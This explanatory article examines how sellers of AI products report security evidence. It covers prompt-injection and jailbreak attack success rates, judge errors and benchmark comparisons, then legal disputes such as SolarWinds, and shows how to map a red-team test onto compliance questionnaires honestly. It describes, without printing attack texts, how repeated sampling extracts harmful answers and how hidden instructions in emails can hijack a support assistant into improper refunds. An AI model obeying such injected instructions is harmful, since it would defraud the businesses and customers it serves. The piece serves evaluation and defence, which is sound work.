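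Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how often repeated sampling alone could produce a harmful response. They took 160 requests from another study, put them to a Llama 2 chat model without any jailbreak, and sampled 50 responses to each at a setting that made the output highly varied. At least one response counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the earlier study had reached 88%, though with a different judge. In a separate experiment with 100 requests, the rate for a single response stayed near 20% across most of the model's settings, but the rate of getting at least one harmful response in 49 rose as the output became more random. Two systems with the same single-attempt rate can therefore differ a good deal in how well they withstand repeated attempts.

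The attacks also have to represent something the buyer cares about. Those 160 supposedly harmful requests included ordinary questions about dating apps. The researchers judged that only one in ten requests in the political activities category would clearly break the AI company's policy if the model complied. A high success rate on such a set mostly reflects how the testers chose their requests. A low rate on a set of weak attacks also mostly reflects the testers' choices, but it favours the seller.

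Using the same judge for both products doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The expected measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes more false alarms on the first system and misses more successes on the second. This could easily happen with support assistants. One might refuse briefly, while another repeats the attacker's request before declining it, and a judge might mistake the repetition for compliance.

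The same model can have quite different attack success rates on successive editions of a benchmark. In July, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quoted Gray Swan results for Opus 5 of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. In September, Anthropic gave 0.4% and 4.8%. By then, Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its attack set. The test setup had also changed to send some requests to an older model, as the finished product does. A buyer who compared July's 2.0% with a rival's September figure would be comparing results from different tests.

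The ranking of two models can also depend on the test. Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 on the September benchmark, where attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% within 15. It did worse in the coding test with 200 attempts per scenario, where 9.26% of attempts succeeded, against 2.68% for Opus 5, and the attacker broke 31 of the 40 scenarios, against 27 for Opus 5. Both results are correct, but they come from different kinds of attack. The benchmark uses a fixed set of 1,804 attacks, while the coding test uses an automated attacker that had practised on the same 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models.

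The setting matters at least as much. Within 15 attempts, the attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1% of the time when it operated a graphical interface, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% when it used other software tools. The gap was wider for Opus 4.6. According to VentureBeat, attacks allowed 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time in a graphical interface and never in a constrained coding environment. A seller that quotes its model maker's best figure should check whether its product resembles the setting where that figure was measured.

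Some details needed to interpret an attack success rate are easy to lose. Anthropic reports that the older model, Opus 4.8, handled 23% of the benchmark requests nominally sent to Fable 5.1. It also discloses that Gray Swan had mislabelled runs in earlier cards, so some tests marked "without thinking" had allowed the model to reason first. In the coding test, adding protective checks to Claude Sonnet 5 without thinking appeared to raise the success rate from 0.15% to 0.20%. With 40 scenarios and 200 attempts at each, that is about 12 successes without the checks and 16 with them, a difference well within ordinary chance. A buyer given only the two percentages might conclude that the checks made attacks more likely to succeed.

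OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the share of indirect prompt injection attacks that the model resists, which rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The change is much more striking when expressed as an attack success rate, which fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. That rate is an average per query, so a hundred independent attempts at 0.21% would succeed at least once about 19% of the time. OpenAI used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, both to train the model and to test it for prompt injection, so an unfamiliar attacker might do better.

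OpenAI ran a jailbreak test that is closer to what a buyer needs. The attackers, which OpenAI had held out of training, adapt over several turns. For a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n. OpenAI reports the results as a curve over budgets, so readers can choose the number of attempts they consider realistic. It also warns that scores from its older cards are generally not directly comparable with the new ones, because the data, graders and policies change.

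A fair comparison of two support assistants would need the same attacker goals, the same number of attempts at each goal, equal effort to adapt the attacks to each product, and one criterion for success, with people checking the judge's accuracy on both. Two sellers working separately will almost never meet these conditions. A buyer who needs a ranking should have one tester attack both products and prefer a table of successes by scenario and number of attempts to a single percentage.

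### Which claims the number supports

If a full test report accompanies it, "12 of 400" supports the activity claim and the result claim, but not the process claim. The interval from 1.7% to 5.2% extends the result claim slightly, from these 400 attempts to other attempts of the same kind against the same version.

An attack success rate is much more useful for disproving the protection claim than for proving it. If even one of the 12 successes is a genuine improper refund, the assistant does not reliably resist prompt injection, regardless of any dispute about sampling or judges. A low rate is better evidence of protection when the testers are more skilled, adapt their attacks and make more attempts, but it never rules out that an attacker will find something they missed.

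An imperfect attack success rate is often better than none. Rerunning the same attacks after a model update can reveal a sharp rise in successes, even if neither count predicts what criminals will achieve. The successful attacks also show engineers what to repair. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red teaming is often valuable because it produces examples of failure, even without a rate. If sellers had to justify every assumption before publishing a figure, they would probably publish nothing, and buyers would be left with only a "yes".

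The objection fails when someone uses the number to justify removing a protection. Suppose one company reads that a filter lets through 1% of attacks, so it allows its assistant to pay refunds without human approval. Another company has no figure, assumes some attacks will succeed, and keeps the approval step. If the filter resembles those that Nasr and colleagues broke, the company with the number is at greater risk. A refund limit and an approval step reduce the damage from a successful attack whether the true rate is 1% or 90%, so a low test result is a poor reason to drop either.

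The number is therefore worth giving to buyers with its conditions. Besides the date, the version and the judge, the assistant's seller could state the 95% interval for attacks of this kind, whether the attackers adapted to the product, and which refunds staff must approve. If the attackers did adapt, the seller should give that result separately, with the number of attempts they needed.

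## When a claim to follow a framework is disputed: SolarWinds and Georgia Tech

A seller that writes "We follow the NIST framework" or reports a score may have to defend that statement to a regulator or a court. Two US cases that ended in 2025 show how challengers read such claims. Both concern ordinary computer security, such as passwords and antivirus software, not AI. SolarWinds and its regulator disagreed about whether following a framework means using it to assess yourself or doing well in the assessment. Georgia Tech was accused of reporting a high score for a computer system that did not exist. Neither case produced a ruling on the framework claim itself.

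### What SolarWinds told its customers

SolarWinds makes software that companies and government agencies use to manage their networks. Before it went public in October 2018, it posted a Security Statement on its website saying that it followed the NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF). The statement also included more specific claims, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later challenged. The SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2024) quotes the company as saying that its software development included penetration testing and that its password policy covered "all applicable information systems, applications, and databases".

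SolarWinds addressed the page to customers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *SEC's Charges Against SolarWinds and Its CISO Highlight Emerging Risks* (2023) quotes the SEC as linking it to people seeking more information about the company's security practices. The page therefore served much the same purpose as a completed questionnaire, but anyone could read it and SolarWinds chose what it covered.

In December 2020, a customer told SolarWinds that someone had hidden malicious code in Orion, its main product. Nearly 18,000 customers had downloaded infected versions, and the attackers used the code against about 100 of them. The US government concluded that Russia was responsible. In October 2023, the SEC sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, alleging that they had misled investors about the company's security.

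The attack did not prove that the Security Statement was false, because a company can follow every practice listed in such a statement and still be breached by a foreign intelligence service. SolarWinds also wrote in *Setting the Record Straight on the SEC and SUNBURST*, its reply to the lawsuit, that nobody yet knew how the attackers had first got in. The SEC therefore needed evidence of SolarWinds' practices before the attack, and it relied largely on the company's own assessments.

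### What the internal assessments recorded

Companies that use the CSF often grade themselves from 0 to 5 in areas such as protecting systems and detecting attacks. In its *Motion to Dismiss Amended Complaint* (2024), SolarWinds reported average scores of 2.5 in 2018 and 3.0 in 2019. The SEC had called the scores pervasively low and cited two 2s and a 1 in individual areas.

These scores measured how far SolarWinds had documented its practices and made them routine. A 2 meant a consistent approach that was "somewhat reactive and undocumented", and a 3 meant a documented, detailed one. In August 2019, the company gave its secure software development a 2. The SEC cited that score as evidence that SolarWinds did not follow a secure development process, while SolarWinds argued that the score showed it followed one but had not documented it adequately.

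Penetration testing received a 4 on the same scorecard, with a note that the company had an established programme and actively monitored it. This is good evidence for a claim about process, but the score doesn't show how many weaknesses the testers found or whether anyone fixed them.

Some of the worst results came from a different assessment. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the SEC alleged that SolarWinds met only a small percentage of the relevant controls and had "no program/practice in place" for the rest. SolarWinds replied that the evidence was mainly a preliminary 2019 self-assessment against NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue and FedRAMP, the US government's certification programme for cloud products. It covered only a few products, none of which the attack affected. SolarWinds wrote that whether it met those standards "has nothing to do with" whether it followed the CSF.

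That reply was slightly overstated. The SEC alleged that SolarWinds had also used SP 800-53 in its CSF assessments, and SolarWinds did not dispute this in its motion. It argued that the two assessments were not interchangeable, partly because FedRAMP requires more than SP 800-53 does. A poor result under one standard is at most a reason to look more closely at the other, as with a partial match in a crosswalk.

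### "We assess ourselves" and "we meet it"

SolarWinds' main defence was that the CSF is voluntary and sets no minimum score. It argued that a company follows the framework by using it to measure its security and plan improvements, so a low score cannot make the claim false. *Takeaways from SEC v. SolarWinds Motion to Dismiss Hearing* (Pillay, Riely and Csoros, 2024) reports the SEC's answer at a hearing in May 2024, which was that claiming to follow the framework without revealing poor scores on critical parts of it is "a materially misleading omission". Judge Paul Engelmayer remarked that this allegation was not the SEC's "strongest one".

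The verb in such a claim determines what evidence could disprove it:

| What a company writes | What would show that it is false |
| --- | --- |
| "We assess ourselves against the framework." | The company carried out no assessments |
| "We follow the framework." | Disputed: no assessments, or poor results in them |
| "We meet the framework's outcomes." | An assessment that records unmet outcomes |
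| "Our average score in 2019 was 3.0 out of 5." | A scorecard with a different average |

SolarWinds' reading fits the framework better, because NIST wrote the CSF as a flexible tool without a pass mark. But a customer who reads "follows the NIST Cybersecurity Framework" on a page about strong passwords and careful testing may well take it as a claim about the quality of the company's security, and so can be misled even if the sentence is true in the company's sense.

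SolarWinds also objected that publishing detailed weaknesses would help hackers. That is a fair reason to keep a list of unrepaired faults private, but an average score gives an attacker very little useful information. Most companies would be reluctant to advertise an average of 2.5, but SolarWinds could have written that it assessed itself against the CSF and published that score.

"We follow the NIST AI RMF" is ambiguous in the same way, since the AI RMF has no pass mark either. The support assistant's seller could leave much less room for dispute about its meaning by writing, "We evaluated this version's security under Measure 2.7 and recorded 12 successful prompt injections in 400 attempts."

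### The ruling of July 2024

Judge Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case on July 18, 2024. According to *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum and Rudawski, 2025), he treated the company's press releases, blog posts and podcasts as "non-actionable corporate puffery", promotional talk too vague to support a fraud claim. He also rejected both the claims about what SolarWinds disclosed after the attack and the SEC's new theory that weak cybersecurity breached the rules on accounting controls.

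The court let the SEC's claims about the Security Statement proceed. SolarWinds had addressed the statement to customers, but it was also part of the information available to investors. The SEC had also alleged in enough detail that the company's real access controls and password practices differed materially from those the statement described. At this stage, a court generally accepts a complaint's well-supported factual allegations as true and decides whether they would amount to a violation. The ruling therefore did not find that the statement was false.

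Lawyers disagree about whether the court let the NIST claim proceed. Tannenbaum and Rudawski write that only the claims about access controls and passwords could proceed. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds* (2024), the claims about every challenged part of the page survived, although the court analysed only those two parts. The second account fits later events better, because in 2025 the two sides were still setting out facts about the framework and software development. On either account, the court did not decide what "follows" means.

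The ruling could encourage sellers to be vague. A seller is unlikely to be sued for writing "We take AI security extremely seriously", whereas "a member of staff approves every refund above 50 dollars" becomes false as soon as the assistant pays a 60-dollar refund without approval. Yet only the second statement is much use to a buyer. A seller can reasonably make it if it keeps records of the approvals, and such records eventually helped SolarWinds.

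### How the SolarWinds case ended

In April 2025, SolarWinds asked the judge to decide the case without a trial. By then both sides had filed a joint statement of facts they no longer disputed. Tannenbaum and Rudawski report that the SEC accepted in this statement that SolarWinds had used the CSF, enforced password complexity, given staff access based on their roles and carried out penetration tests. MLex's *SolarWinds moves for judgment against US SEC claims over cyberattack* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the SEC "all but concedes the point".

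The parties announced a settlement in principle in July but never completed it. On November 20, the SEC dropped the case with prejudice, so it cannot bring the same claims again. Under the SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025), SolarWinds and Brown paid nothing and gave up any claims against the government over the litigation. In its public notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC said that the dismissal was at its discretion and did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case.

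The dismissal is therefore a poor guide to future cases. Tannenbaum and Rudawski link it to the new administration's narrower enforcement priorities, and warn that another court could have reached a different outcome on slightly different facts. The agreed facts are more informative. They support SolarWinds' claim that it used the framework, but they do not show that it used it well.

In a brief on the website of the law firm Cooley, current and former security officers argued that the SEC's claims could discourage candid self-assessment. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* describes a similar fear that the SEC's strategy would "weaponize" honest internal risk assessments. If an honest 2 on a scorecard can become evidence of fraud, staff have a reason to record a 3 or to write nothing down. Red-team reports carry the same risk because a good one lists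 ways to break the product.

This is a strong argument against punishing companies for finding faults, but a much weaker defence for a company whose public page contradicts its internal reports. Tannenbaum and Rudawski advise companies to base public statements on verified technical facts. At the company selling the assistant, the person who writes the security page should read the test report first and check the page again after each new test.

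### Georgia Tech's score of 98

Georgia Tech's dispute began with a security score it had to submit to the Department of Defense. The Georgia Tech Research Corporation contracts with government agencies for research at the university, including work for the US Air Force and the defence research agency DARPA. Contractors that handle certain defence information must apply the security controls in another NIST document, SP 800-171, and send the department a summary score for the systems that store or access that information. In December 2020, Georgia Tech and the corporation submitted a score of 98, on a scale with a maximum of 110, for the whole campus.

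In *United States Files Suit Against the Georgia Institute of Technology*, the Department of Justice alleged that this score was false because Georgia Tech had no campus-wide IT system for it to describe. The department said the score was instead for a "fictitious" or "virtual" environment and did not apply to any system that would ever handle the protected information.

The real systems included the computers in the university's Astrolavos Lab, which did sensitive cyber-defence research. The government alleged that the lab had no security plan until February 2020, and that the plan it then adopted left out some of the laptops, desktops and servers it should have covered. The lab also allegedly had no antivirus software until December 2021, because the professor in charge objected to it and Georgia Tech gave way. If the allegations are true, the score of 98 was on file for a year while a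 lab doing the contracted work lacked this basic protection.

Christopher Craig and Kyle Koza, two former members of Georgia Tech's cybersecurity team, sued in 2022 under the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered. The government took over part of the case in August 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Tech, Justice Department Finalize Fraud Settlement* (2025) reports that the parties reached a tentative settlement after mediation and told the court about it in May 2025.

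The final settlement, for $875,000, came on September 30, 2025. Craig and Koza received $201,250 of it, or 23%, according to the Department of Justice's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*. The announcement contains no admission by Georgia Tech, and the department states in it that the claims were allegations only and that liability had not been determined.

The amount is weak evidence of who was right. The False Claims Act allows the government to recover three times its losses plus penalties, so a defendant may settle to avoid that risk even when the government's case is weak. The government may also accept a small sum when its case is strong. Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech 'Worked Hard to Educate' DOJ* (2025) called the sum surprisingly small and compared it with Penn State's earlier $1.25 million settlement.

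An ordinary buyer can't use the False Claims Act, which protects government money. But the case shows that insiders are more likely than the customer to notice a bad score. The Department of Defense received only a number, while Craig and Koza could compare it with the computers where they worked. A company has a problem if its security staff wouldn't recognise their own product in its questionnaire answers, even if no customer has complained.

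### A score belongs to a defined system

Even a correctly calculated score of 98 would have been useless to an official deciding whether to trust the Astrolavos Lab with defence data if it described an imaginary, well-protected campus network. The reader has to know which computers a score describes before its size can matter.

The support assistant's seller could make a similar mistake without inventing anything. It might measure a 3% attack success rate on a demonstration version with every filter switched on, then report 3% for "our AI platform". If every customer's settings differ from the demonstration's, the 3% doesn't describe any assistant in use.

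Averages cause the same trouble. If the seller tests two products with 400 attempts each, and attacks succeed 1% of the time on one and 9% on the other, the combined rate is 5%, which is wrong for both products. That figure would badly mislead a buyer of the weaker product and needlessly worry a buyer of the stronger one.

A buyer can guard against both mistakes by asking the seller which running system the number applies to and whether the contract covers that system. The buyer should check the scope of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in the same way.

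### The allegations against Delve

In both the SolarWinds and Georgia Tech cases, someone had produced an assessment, but in 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a startup that sells AI-powered help with security certification, of supplying evidence for work that nobody had done. The writer, DeepDelver, alleged in *Delve* that the company gave customers fabricated records of board meetings, tests and processes. DeepDelver also alleged that the company in effect wrote the auditors' conclusions, and that supposedly independent auditors signed them.

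Delve disputes the accusations. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve says the audit reports resemble each other because they use standard industry templates. It adds that several clients, including the AI coding company Lovable, have announced they are moving to rival platforms. Development Corporate, a weaker source, reports that Delve also denied generating the reports. The same source reports that 99.8% of the 494 SOC 2 reports examined contained identical boilerplate, and mentions repeated grammatical errors and nonsensical sentences.

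Shared wording alone doesn't prove fabrication, because auditors reuse standard text and a mistake in a template will reappear in every report built on it. Clients leaving doesn't prove it either, since a company may leave just to protect its reputation. It would be much harder to explain identical test results for companies with different systems, or a record of a meeting that the supposed participants say never took place.

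Buyers can guard against this kind of problem without knowing whether the allegations are true. They can ask the auditor directly which records it examined and who supplied them. They can also ask for details specific to the product. For example, the assistant's seller could show a buyer some of the 12 successful emails on a shared screen, with the time of each attempt and the log of what the assistant did next, without handing over the attack texts.

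## One test report matched to three documents

A seller can avoid many such disputes by checking each entry against its evidence before sending it. For the support assistant, the same test report supports much of an entry under NIST's Measure 2.7, part of one under ISO/IEC 42001, and very little of a "yes" in the AI-CAIQ. The work takes six steps:

1. Read the item in the edition that the buyer or auditor is using.
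2. Decide which kind of claim the entry would make: activity, process, result or protection.
3. Find the evidence, including records other than the test report.
4. Check that the system, version and test conditions match those the entry will describe.
5. Name whatever is missing.
6. Write an entry that claims no more than the evidence supports.

### How NIST's assessors check a control

The middle steps follow a method from ordinary computer security, set out in SP 800-53A, NIST's guide to assessing the controls in its SP 800-53 catalogue. NIST (2022) published the current edition, Revision 5, and patched it in November 2023. According to NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* page, an assessment determines whether controls are implemented correctly, operate as intended and produce the desired outcome. For a filter on the assistant's incoming email, this means checking separately whether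 someone set it up properly, whether every email passes through it, and whether it stops hidden instructions.

Assessors split a control into statements they can judge one at a time. In Revision 4, NIST splits its control on backups into seven. One is that the organisation has defined how often it will back up users' data, and another is that it makes the backups that often. A company that schedules nightly backups but skips half of them meets the first statement and fails the second.

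The assessor has three methods. *Examine* means to read, inspect or observe something, such as a policy, a log or a filter's settings. *Interview* means to discuss it with the people responsible. *Test* means to exercise a mechanism or activity under specified conditions and compare its actual behaviour with what was expected. By that definition, the test of the assistant is incomplete if the seller recorded the results of 400 attempts but never wrote down what result it would accept.

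A test report isn't always evidence from the *test* method. If the item concerns a company's testing procedure, the assessor examines the report as a record that staff followed the procedure once. To test the procedure, the assessor could submit a version of the AI system known to be faulty and see whether anyone blocks its release.

Each method has two attributes, depth and coverage, and each attribute can be basic, focused or comprehensive. Depth is how closely the assessor looks. According to NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview*, an assessor doing a basic reading of a document checks for the required content and obvious errors, while a comprehensive reading is a thorough analysis. Coverage is the number and kinds of things the assessor looks at. Basic coverage is a representative sample, focused coverage adds particularly important items, and comprehensive coverage adds more items still.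 According to *800-53a*, an unofficial set of notes on Revision 5, comprehensive testing also requires substantial knowledge of how the system works internally, such as its source code. Sending the assistant 4,000 English emails instead of 400 would therefore add little to either attribute. Testing attacks in attachments would add coverage, and giving the testers the assistant's code and instructions would add depth.

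For each statement, the assessor records "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". The second finding can mean that there is a possible fault or that the assessor couldn't get enough information to decide. Buyers can therefore record a missing report as "other than satisfied" without accusing the seller of anything. The assessor has to write down which parts of the control are affected and why, because a count alone would mix known weaknesses with missing paperwork.

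All of this can be done on a small scale. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) restates the method for SP 800-171, the standard behind Georgia Tech's score. It sets no expected number of methods or objects. An hour with the test report, the written procedure and the person who approves releases may be enough for a questionnaire answer.

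NIST wrote SP 800-53A for its own catalogue, so it contains no official way to split an AI-CAIQ question, a Measure outcome or an ISO control. However, MITRE's *SAFE-AI* already builds on NIST's security standards to select and assess controls for AI systems.

### Claim, argument and evidence

An assurance case organises a body of evidence into an argument that some claim about a system is true. It shows readers why the evidence should convince them, which a list of findings doesn't do.

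Suppose the seller claims that the assistant resists prompt injection and offers the test report as evidence. The argument is roughly that only 3% of the testers' attacks succeeded and that real attackers will do no better. Few security managers would sign their name to the second claim, but a mapping that consists only of "see red-team report, page 9" depends on the same unstated assumption.

A narrower claim can have a much better argument:

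- **Claim:** The assistant cannot pay a refund above 50 dollars unless a member of staff approves it.
- **Argument:** The payment software checks the limit itself, so an attacker who controls everything the model writes still can't exceed it.
- **Evidence:** The payment software's settings, a review of its code, and a test in which it rejected forged requests for larger refunds.

This protection claim doesn't depend on the attack success rate, but an attacker might still obtain twenty refunds of 49 dollars each, or fool the employee who approves the larger ones. The seller should list such doubts beside the claim and ask someone with no stake in the sale to look for more, because it is easy to argue persuasively for a conclusion reached in advance.

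The wording of the claim also matters in compliance work. In Ross and Pillitteri's version, the claim is compliance with the requirements of SP 800-171. A seller could build a complete case that it complies with Measure 2.7 without showing that the assistant is secure.

### The AI-CAIQ question

The three entries below also rely on the following invented facts. The seller's own security staff tested version 2.3 of the assistant on September 14, 2026. They hid instructions in English emails without attachments, and nobody checked the automated judge's verdicts. The seller's written testing strategy requires a prompt-injection test of every release but sets no limit on successful attacks. On November 2, the seller released version 2.4 without repeating the test. The new version can also change a customer's delivery address. A buyer who signs a contract in December will get version 2.4.

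The buyer's AI-CAIQ includes the question based on control AIS-05, which concerns a testing strategy with criteria for accepting new versions. A "yes" would be a process claim. The seller can split it into three parts:

| Part of the item | Evidence | Finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The seller has a testing strategy that covers prompt injection | Examine the written strategy | Satisfied |
| The strategy sets acceptance criteria | Examine the same document, which has no limit on successful attacks | Other than satisfied |
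| Staff apply the strategy to new versions | Interview the release manager and examine the test records, which cover 2.3 but not 2.4 | Other than satisfied |

A hurried compliance officer might write:

> Yes. We red-team the assistant for prompt injection before each release. See attached report.

The evidence supports this instead:

> No. Our written strategy calls for a prompt-injection test of each release but does not yet set a limit on successful attacks. We tested version 2.3 on September 14, 2026, and an automated judge counted 12 successes in 400 attempts. We have not tested version 2.4, the current release. We will set a limit and test version 2.4 by January 15, 2027.

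The answer is now "no" instead of "yes", and it omits "before each release" because version 2.4 disproves that claim. It still cites the report, but only as evidence of one test of an older version.

A "yes" would be wrong here, even with the same explanation underneath in the section that the Cloud Security Alliance provides for justifying answers. The acceptance criteria are part of the question, so the explanation would contradict the answer, and if the buyer's software imported only the answers, the buyer would see an incorrect "yes". Answering "yes" with that explanation would be fair if the question were only whether the company tests for prompt injection.

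### Measure 2.7

Measure 2.7 calls for the seller to evaluate security and resilience and document the results. The test report is direct evidence for the security part. If the seller's risk analysis lists hidden instructions in email and access to other customers' data, the 400 attempts at the first and 200 at the second tested risks the seller had identified.

The version doesn't match, however. An attacker who hijacks version 2.4 can divert a parcel, which was impossible in version 2.3. The seller should add that risk to its analysis before deciding what to test. The file also contains nothing on resilience.

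An overstated entry in the seller's NIST file would be:

> Measure 2.7: met. Red teaming confirmed that the assistant is secure and resilient.

A corrected one would be:

> We partly meet Measure 2.7 of AI RMF 1.0, for version 2.3 only. On September 14, 2026, we evaluated prompt injection through English emails (12 of 400 attempts succeeded) and access to other customers' data (0 of 200). An automated judge counted the successes, and nobody has checked its verdicts. We have not evaluated email attachments, recovery after an attack, or the address-change tool in version 2.4.

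The corrected entry differs mainly in reporting a test result instead of claiming protection, which the seller couldn't support and didn't need to claim. The missing limit on successful attacks, which made the AI-CAIQ answer a "no", doesn't matter here because Measure 2.7 sets no pass mark. The last sentence of the corrected entry also starts the list of unmeasured risks that NIST asks for under Measure 1.1.

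### ISO/IEC 42001's verification and validation control

Control A.6.2.4 leaves the methods and criteria to the organisation, so the entry makes a process claim. The Statement of Applicability needs only a line stating that the control applies and why. The test report belongs in the seller's list of evidence for its auditor, along with the functional tests, which show whether the assistant answers ordinary questions and pays legitimate refunds. This example assumes that the seller has functional tests for both versions.

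The overstated line in that list is short:

> A.6.2.4: implemented. The assistant passed red teaming on September 14.

"Passed" has no meaning here, because nobody had set a criterion. A better entry is:

> Control A.6.2.4 applies to the assistant and is partly implemented. Section 3 of the testing strategy describes the test methods. The records cover functional tests of versions 2.3 and 2.4 and a prompt-injection test of version 2.3. An acceptance criterion for prompt injection and a prompt-injection test of version 2.4 are missing. The head of engineering is responsible for supplying both by January 15, 2027.

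The test report is now one record among several rather than the whole proof, and the gaps have an owner and a date. An auditor may well ask the release manager why version 2.4 went out without the test that the company's strategy required. The entry shows that the company noticed the omission before the auditor did, but it doesn't excuse it.

Comparing the three entries also helps the seller decide what to do next. A test of version 2.4 would improve all of them. Setting a limit on successful attacks would improve the AI-CAIQ and ISO entries, and a recovery drill would improve only the NIST one. The seller should set the limit before running the new test, because if it sees the result first, it will probably choose a limit that the result meets.

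### When evidence expires

The statement "On September 14, 12 of 400 attempts on version 2.3 succeeded" will remain true, but using it in answers about the seller's current product will gradually become harder to justify. NIST SP 800-53A lists three things to consider before reusing an old assessment: what has changed, how much time has passed, and how independent the assessor was. Time matters mainly because an older result is more likely to predate some change. The assessor's independence doesn't change with time, so a self-assessment can never satisfy an item that requires an outside assessor.

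NIST counts new information about threats among the changes, so evidence can expire even if nobody has touched the product. For the assistant, these changes should trigger a new test:

| Change | Why the old result may no longer apply | What to test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New model or model version | The model may follow hidden instructions more readily | Both sets of attacks |
| New system prompt (the seller's standing instructions to the model) | An edit may weaken a rule or make two rules conflict | Both sets of attacks |
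| New tool or wider permissions | A successful attack can do new kinds of harm | Attacks that aim at the new power |
| New data source, such as attachments or web pages | Attackers have another place to hide instructions | Attacks hidden in that source |
| Newly published attack technique | The old attacks did not include it | The new technique, on the unchanged product |

The notes on Revision 5 recommend concentrating on the controls that a change may have affected. A seller that adds an address-change tool doesn't have to repeat the penetration test of its login page. If it only corrects a spelling mistake in the system prompt, quickly rerunning the attacks that succeeded earlier would be enough, rather than three weeks of red teaming.

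Some buyers will also expect outside assessments. Under control A&A-03 of the AICM, sellers arrange independent assessments in response to significant changes or emerging risks. The Cloud Security Alliance gives new model deployments, changes in regulation and security incidents as examples. A&A-02 also calls for one at least once a year.

The seller knows when it edits its own prompt, but it may not know when its model supplier changes something. NIST advises assessors who depend on someone else's system to review the contract and any other assessments of that system. The contract can require notice before the supplier changes or withdraws a model. The seller can also select a dated version of the model, if the supplier offers one, because an undated name may later refer to a newer model. It can also log which model the supplier reports using for each reply.

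Even these steps can miss a change, because a supplier may alter the filters around a model or send some requests to a different one, as Anthropic did in the benchmark runs of Fable 5.1. The seller can look for the effects by running a small, fixed set of attacks every week. Suppose it runs 100 attacks, of which about three normally succeed, and investigates whenever eight or more do. If the attempts are independent, it will get a false alarm about once every two years. If the true success rate jumps to 15%, the seller has about a 99% chance of noticing in the first week. If the rate only doubles to 6%, the chance is about 25%. The weekly check can therefore detect a large increase in successful attacks, but it can't replace the full test.

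### Recording evidence in OSCAL

Keeping track of versions, dates and limits across three documents is tedious, and software could do much of it. The Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) is NIST's machine-readable format for security controls and assessments, and FedRAMP already uses it. Its document types include control catalogues, assessment plans, assessment results and plans for fixing failures.

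In *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026) propose 16 more properties so that OSCAL can also hold evidence about AI systems. These record what a company measured, the threshold it applied, why it chose that threshold, which risk the check relates to, and whether a failure should stop the process or only produce a warning. Their open-source software runs alongside the training or use of a model, compares measurements with the thresholds and writes the results in OSCAL. Cilla Ugarte founded the company that maintains the software.

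The team tried it on two systems. One was a credit-scoring model trained on a public set of 1,000 loan records, with five checks on data, accuracy and fairness. Four checks passed. The fifth compared how often different age groups received the favourable outcome and found a ratio of 0.286, below the minimum of 0.50, so the software recorded a risk and opened an item in the repair plan. In its strictest mode, it would have halted the training. The team then adjusted the data to reduce the gender gap, which fell to 0.012 with accuracy at 79.5%, but left the age problem for a later round.

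The other system was a published model that identifies 105 anatomical structures in CT scans. The software produced 37 results, broken down by patients' age and sex, without changing the model's code. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues don't report the model's accuracy, so this trial mainly shows that the same software can handle a very different system.

Neither trial involved a language model or an attacker, and the team leaves language models to future work. The support assistant would need new measurements, such as an attack success rate, and the seller would still have to run the attacks. The format could then be quite useful. A missing threshold would appear as an empty field, and when version 2.4 came out, a program could list every piece of evidence that covered only version 2.3.

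The software checks its output against NIST's official schema, which defines how an OSCAL file must be structured. This check can find a missing field or a badly formatted date, but it can't determine whether the evidence is relevant. The assistant's record would pass whether the testers hid their 400 attacks in emails, the route that matters, or typed them into a chat window that no customer uses.

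The article contains mistakes that no schema would catch. One table matches the EU AI Act's requirement for human oversight to "Govern 6.3" in the NIST framework, but Govern 6 ends at 6.2. NIST covers oversight processes in Map 3.5, which the table matches to transparency. The same table labels ISO's A.6.2.4 "Activity records", although the control covers verification and validation. In the credit-scoring results, the gender ratio passes at 0.818, against a minimum of 0.80, but the article then gives rates for women and men with a ratio of 0.787, which would fail. A schema would accept either ratio. The two figures may come from different parts of the data, but the article doesn't explain the difference.

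Buyers also might not see the qualifications. By design, software that doesn't recognise the new properties ignores them. This lets older tools read the files, but a buyer's tool might display "satisfied" and leave out the reason for the threshold.

### Whether honest answers lose sales

A careful seller will sometimes lose the contract to a worse product, because the buyer awards points for "yes" and a competitor with weaker testing will tick every box. This is particularly likely when the form has no space for comments or a single "no" rules a seller out. A sales manager could therefore object that this approach is unrealistic.

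Often, though, the seller can do the missing work more easily than it can defend its answer. The assistant's seller answered "no" to the AI-CAIQ question because it lacked a limit on successful attacks and a test of version 2.4. Agreeing on a limit might take one meeting, and the test about three weeks. If the seller then keeps to its strategy, it can truthfully answer "yes" on every later questionnaire. An unsupported "yes" would have hidden that this work was worth doing.

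Many other questions already allow an honest "yes" with the test's date and version in a comment. That answer scores the same as "yes" alone, and a reviewer who reads the comment has less to ask about.

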